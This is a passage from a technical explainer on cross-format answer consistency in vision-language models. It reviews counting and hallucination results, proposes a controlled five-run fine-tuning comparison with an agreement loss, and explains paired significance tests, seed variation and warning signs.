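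The method reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency between open and closed answers by 15% on SeedBench's counting questions. The measure includes only questions with correct open answers, and those answers could not change, so the drop means that more of the closed answers were correct. The model could still have made new errors on questions that it had answered correctly only in closed form, because the measure excludes them.

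The method in its current form does not help with open-ended counting, because the learned vectors never appear in open-ended prompts and so cannot change the model's count.

### Mixed results on hallucination

Fan and colleagues also tested five models on two hallucination benchmarks with yes/no questions. POPE covers the presence of objects, and HallusionBench includes visual illusions and pictures that contradict common knowledge. Each cell gives percentage accuracy before and after training.

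| Model | POPE | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 84.6 → 85.0 | 64.6 → 66.1 |
| GLM4.1V-9B | 88.5 → 87.2 | 63.7 → 67.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 88.8 → 89.1 | 66.0 → 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.7 → 88.7 | 71.5 → 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.3 → 89.4 | 71.1 → 72.3 |

The average change was +0.1 points on POPE and +0.8 on HallusionBench. GLM4.1V lost 1.3 points on POPE, and Qwen2.5-VL lost 2.7 on HallusionBench. All five models improved on V\*Bench, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The training seems to be more reliable at helping a model find small objects than at stopping it from reporting absent ones. That fits the account of attention, since a missing object has no correct region to attend to.

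### An older attempt to match attention

In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) tried to match a model's attention between related questions. They collected 238,000 simple questions whose answers support a harder one. For example, "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" supports "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" Their method, SQuINT, trained a model to answer both questions correctly and penalized differences between its attention maps for the two questions.

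Consistency was measured as the share of simple questions the model got right when it had also answered the harder question correctly. A balanced version of the test limited the benefit of habitual answers.

| Training | Consistency | Consistency, balanced test | Accuracy on harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 75.7% | 69.6% |
| Simple questions added | 76.2% | 74.6% | 69.6% |
| Simple questions and attention loss | 76.8% | 75.8% | 69.9% |

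Most of the 5.1-point gain in consistency came from training on the simple questions. That gain disappeared on the balanced test, so the model had probably learned which answers were common. The attention loss added 0.6 points on the ordinary test and 1.2 on the balanced one, where it only offset the drop caused by the extra questions. Neither change helped much on the harder questions, which correspond to a primary task.

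Matching the maps did not make the model attend to the regions that people use. In *SOrT-ing VQA Models*, Dharur, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) found that the correlation between heatmaps of the model's important regions and human attention was 0.080 for the untuned model and 0.060 after SQuINT. Two maps can match while both miss the relevant object.

Dharur and colleagues replaced attention with a measure based on gradients, which estimates how strongly each internal value affects the answer. They also trained the model to keep unrelated questions apart. The correlation with human attention rose to 0.103, which is still very weak. Consistency was 78.4%, compared with 75.1% for SQuINT in the same test, but accuracy on the harder questions fell by about one point.

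### Which format is the better guide

*Tinted Frames* treats the open question as the reliable format, while Han and colleagues used short yes/no answers to correct long descriptions. The two choices are compatible because "open" covers two different tasks. The open questions in *Tinted Frames* ask for one fact and usually get an answer of a few words. When the model writes a caption, it decides what to mention, which gives it many chances to add something plausible but false.

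A model's own caption can make its answers less accurate. In *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on HallusionBench fell from 61.2% to 51.3% when it was given its own caption along with the picture. Captions tend to omit small objects and those near the edge, and the model may then rely on the caption instead of a detail it could have read from the picture.

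Models usually score higher on closed questions than on short open ones. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports about 90% accuracy with answer options and 66% without them on the same undamaged inputs. The higher scores do not make closed answers better evidence, since models in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy without seeing the video the questions were about.

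Suppose a model can count the dogs in 60% of pictures and guesses in the rest. If half of its guesses are right on yes/no questions, it scores 80%, and 75% of its correct answers come from counting. If a fifth of its guesses are right on open questions, it scores 68%, and 88% of its correct answers come from counting. A correct open answer is therefore stronger evidence that the model counted the dogs, but a wrong one may only mean that it failed to produce the number without help.

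*Tinted Frames* starts from correct open answers, so its inconsistency rate counts only cases where the closed answer is wrong and the open one is right. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) also counts the reverse, for questions about long recordings. Excluding partly correct open answers, models were right only in multiple choice in 19% of cases and only in open form in 6%. If the same pattern holds for images, models answer closed questions correctly more often than open ones, though partly through lucky guesses.

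The best guide also depends on the kind of fact being checked. Han and colleagues checked LLaVA-1.5-7B's "yes" answers by hand and found that they were right 97% of the time about whether an object was present, 82% about attributes (which include quantities in their scheme), and 74% about relations. Counting and spatial relations are also among the categories where closed answers most often contradicted a correct open one. A trainer could therefore reasonably use yes/no answers to remove invented objects from captions, but should be much more careful about using them to correct a count.

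## Running a comparison that can settle the question

The 2024 counting study added question formats and training examples at the same time, and the text experiment that kept the amount of training equal used no images. A trainer can separate the possible causes by fine-tuning five copies of one model on overlapping sets of questions about the same photographs.

### Five training runs

Suppose the primary task is the open count. The trainer collects 20,000 photographs that each show at least three labeled kinds of object. MSCOCO should have enough, since its training photographs average 2.8 kinds each. A random draw assigns the three kinds in each photograph to the roles that dogs, bicycles and people play in this table:

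| Run | Questions about each photograph | Examples | Open counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Open count of the dogs | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Size-matched | Open counts of the dogs, the bicycles and the people | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Different facts | Open count of the dogs, yes/no about the bicycles, multiple choice about the people | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Same facts | Open count, yes/no and multiple choice, all about the dogs | 60,000 | 20,000 |
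| Agreement | The Same facts questions, with an added agreement objective | 60,000 | 20,000 |

Each question is a separate example with one answer, so the four larger sets have equal numbers of examples and answer labels. Keeping the questions separate also prevents the model from copying a count from an earlier answer.

Each neighboring pair of runs tests one explanation:

- **Direct and Size-matched** show what more practice at the primary task is worth.
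- **Size-matched and Different facts** use the same photographs and the same 60,000 facts. Replacing open counts with other formats is the only change.
- **Different facts and Same facts** have the same mix of formats and identical open counts. Only Same facts asks about one fact in several ways, so a gain here would support the idea that fitting answers together helps. A tie would suggest that variety is enough.
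- **Same facts and Agreement** show whether the agreement objective adds anything to correct answers.

The comparison between Different facts and Same facts is slightly uneven, because Different facts covers 60,000 distinct facts and Same facts only 20,000. A win for Same facts would therefore be strong evidence, but a narrow loss would be ambiguous because the smaller number of facts could explain it.

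The agreement objective should work with the training algorithm of the other runs. Otherwise a change of algorithm could explain the result, as in the comparison by Jing and colleagues. One option is to penalize the gap between two probabilities:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{yes}} - p_m)^2.$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability that the model answers "$m$" to the open question, $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probability that it accepts the claim "there are $m$ dogs", and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model answers "3" with probability 0.5 but accepts "there are 3 dogs" with probability 0.8, the penalty is 0.09$\lambda$. The penalty is zero whenever the two probabilities match, even if both are high for a wrong count, so training still needs the ordinary loss on correct answers.

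All five runs need an equally thorough learning-rate search, using photographs outside the test set. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that new methods often lost their advantage over plain LoRA once every method had well-chosen settings. A comparison that tunes only the new method is therefore likely to favor it.

The choice of which parameters to train can also affect the result. *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) taught LLaVA-OneVision five skills in turn, including counting. Training only the connector, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2024, improved each skill by an average of 2.3 points as the model learned it, compared with 24.9 points when training only the attention weight matrices in the language model. A comparison of training sets that updates only the connector may therefore find small differences because the model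 has learned little from any of them.

### What to measure

For the primary task, the basic scores are exact accuracy and MAE, reported separately for small, medium and large counts. The average signed error also shows whether a model tends to count too few or too many. The test should include some questions about objects that are absent from the image, since strong models can fail to answer zero.

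To measure agreement, the tester asks about each test object in all the trained formats, before and after training. The tester should report separately the pairs of answers that are both correct, the pairs that agree on a wrong answer, and the pairs that contradict each other. In the eye-chart test of *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), for example, Gemini's fast mode repeated its own answers 96% of the time but was right only 43%.

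For yes/no questions, the tester needs to measure how often the model answers "yes" to true claims and how often it does so to false ones. Together, these rates help distinguish a model that sees better from one that just answers "no" more often. The test should also include a question format that none of the runs has used, such as the comparison "Are there more dogs than bicycles?"

Each type of hallucination needs its own score, because a model can be good at avoiding one and poor at avoiding another. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, GPT-5 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on object existence (78.4% to 75.4%) but lower on counting (49.1% to 57.5%). Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 65.4% on existence and 28.0% on counting. An overall score could hide an increase in invented objects if counting improved at the same time.

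General ability matters because training on counts can affect unrelated answers. When Zhu and colleagues trained the whole language model on the five skills, its average score on eight other benchmarks fell by 23.3 points. Training only the attention matrices lowered it by 0.6 points. During counting training, they measured how much probability the model gave to number words while captioning ordinary pictures. This probability rose as the other scores fell, with a rank correlation of 0.84. One model trained on counts captioned a picture with "There are 2 photos in the photo". A trainer can run this captioning check during training with little compute.

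### Testing two models on the same questions

On the 20,200 questions of the 2024 test, an accuracy $p$ of 0.30 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{20{,}200}} \approx 0.003,$$

or 0.32 percentage points. If two models took separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference between them would be 0.46 points. When both take the same test, a paired comparison can do better, because the many questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, cannot favor either one.

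Of $N$ questions, let $b$ be the number that only model A answers correctly, and $c$ the number that only model B does. The difference in accuracy is $(c-b)/N$, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/N$ when the models are close. Suppose Direct scores 30% and Same facts 31%, with $b = 909$ and $c = 1{,}111$. The standard error is then 0.22 points, about half the unpaired figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing wherever possible because it reduces the error without requiring more data.

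An exact version of this test, called McNemar's test, treats each of the $b+c$ questions as a coin toss. If neither model is better, the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed is

$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\, 2^{-(b+c)}\right).$$

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, applied it to versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had to pick the one true statement out of three about a photograph. The best fine-tuned version corrected 35 of the best untuned version's errors and introduced 8 new ones ($p = 0.00004$). Compared with another fine-tuned version, it corrected 11 errors and introduced 7 ($p = 0.48$), so that difference could easily be chance.

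Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same photograph are not, and neither are different formats of the same question. A bootstrap accounts for this dependence if it draws whole photographs at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. The spread of the recalculated differences gives the interval. The same procedure works for macro-F1, which has no simple formula for its standard error.

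### Why one training run is not enough

A paired test compares two trained models, so it cannot show whether the same training method would win again with another random seed. Hoque and Hossain found that increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate from 4.9% to 3.9% with their original seed, and the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. When they repeated both trainings with three new seeds, the improvement disappeared, with average error rates of 3.97% and 4.03%.

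Variation between runs depends on the model and the task. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.09 points on POPE and 0.3 to 0.6 on four broader benchmarks across three training runs of the multimodal model Qwen3.5-2B. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports 0.9 to 1.6 points on four tasks for LoRA training of the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. Text models can vary more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 on one language task, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. None of these tasks is counting objects in photographs, so a trainer has to measure the variation for that task separately.

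If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and each method has $k$ seeds, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is roughly

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{questions}}^2 + \frac{2s^2}{k}}.$$

With the paired standard error of 0.22 points from above, the results are:

| Standard deviation between runs | 1 seed | 3 seeds | 5 seeds | 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
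| 1.5 points | 2.13 | 1.24 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

A gain should be about twice its standard error before anyone relies on it. The 2024 study found an average macro-F1 gain of 1.7 points. That would just meet this threshold with one seed if runs vary by 0.5 points, but would fall slightly short even with five seeds if they vary by 1.5 points.

Five seeds per method is a reasonable start. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares two methods over three seeds and reports gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. The average is 3.15, with a 95% interval from 1.64 to 4.65. Five seeds with the same spread would halve the width of that interval, partly because three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. *AQLoRA* (2026) describes two methods whose variability seemed to differ enormously after three runs each, until a fourth run of each removed most of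 the difference.

Using the same seed for both methods does not remove random variation from the comparison. In the AQLoRA experiments, three runs with an identical seed varied as much as six runs with different seeds, because the training software did not force the calculations to be repeatable. Matching runs by seed can even widen the interval around the difference between the methods, as it did in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), where seeds that gave good results with one method tended to give slightly poor results with the other.

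Testing five methods with five seeds each takes 25 training runs. A trainer who can't do that many should drop methods before seeds, keeping Different facts and Same facts to learn whether agreement matters, or Size-matched and Same facts to choose how to train a product.

The trainer should also name the comparisons in advance and correct for their number. Under Holm's method, the smallest of four $p$-values must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on. Hoque and Hossain had one comparison with $p = 0.009$, which rose to 0.23 after they corrected for all 45 pairs of systems. The apparent gain also disappeared with new seeds.

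Failing to find a difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good. To conclude that, the trainer should decide beforehand how small a difference would not matter, perhaps one point either way, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises but accuracy does not | The answers are settling on shared errors | Compare the share of pairs that agree on a wrong answer before and after training |
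| Small counts improve and large ones worsen | Small counts dominate the training set, or the model can copy counts from the text | Tally the model's answers for each true count |
| MAE changes much more than accuracy | A few answers are extremely large | Look at the median error and the largest errors |
| Yes/no accuracy rises along with a shift in the yes-rate | The model has a new default answer | Score true and false claims separately |
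| The gain disappears against Size-matched | The original gain came from more training | Report the size-matched result as the main one |
| Trained formats improve but the unseen one does not | The model has learned a style of question | Test a second unseen format |
| Much of the gain remains with blank images | The model has learned to answer from the text | Balance the answers and retrain |
| Captions fill up with numbers | Counting practice has changed the model's general habits | Train fewer parameters, or mix in other tasks |
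| One seed shows a large gain and the others do not | Luck in training | Report every seed and the average |

### Choosing a method

For a product that uses one format, the deciding comparison is between Size-matched and the best multi-format run, scored only on that format. The trainer should choose multi-format training if it wins by a margin that matters, the win holds up across seeds, and it does not make the errors larger or damage general ability. Otherwise direct fine-tuning is better, because it is simpler and it did slightly better in the size-matched text experiment. Higher agreement between formats does not justify lower accuracy here, since users never see the other formats.

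Size-matched needs 60,000 correct counts, while Same facts needs only 20,000, because a program can write the extra questions from the same counts. As an exception to the rule, a trainer with only 20,000 counts should compare Same facts with a Direct run that repeats its questions three times.

Multi-format training is the natural default for a product that uses many formats, but the right score depends on how people use the product. If each user asks about a fact once, in any format, the score should be average accuracy weighted by how common each format is. If the product presents the same fact in several formats, such as a count in a report and a yes/no alert, the score should be the share of facts it gets right in all of them. In either case, the trainer should set a minimum accuracy for any format where mistakes have serious consequences.

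If that score is equal for Same facts and Different facts, the trainer can use whichever set is cheaper to build. The agreement objective is worth adding only if it makes more pairs of answers correct without making more pairs agree on a wrong answer.
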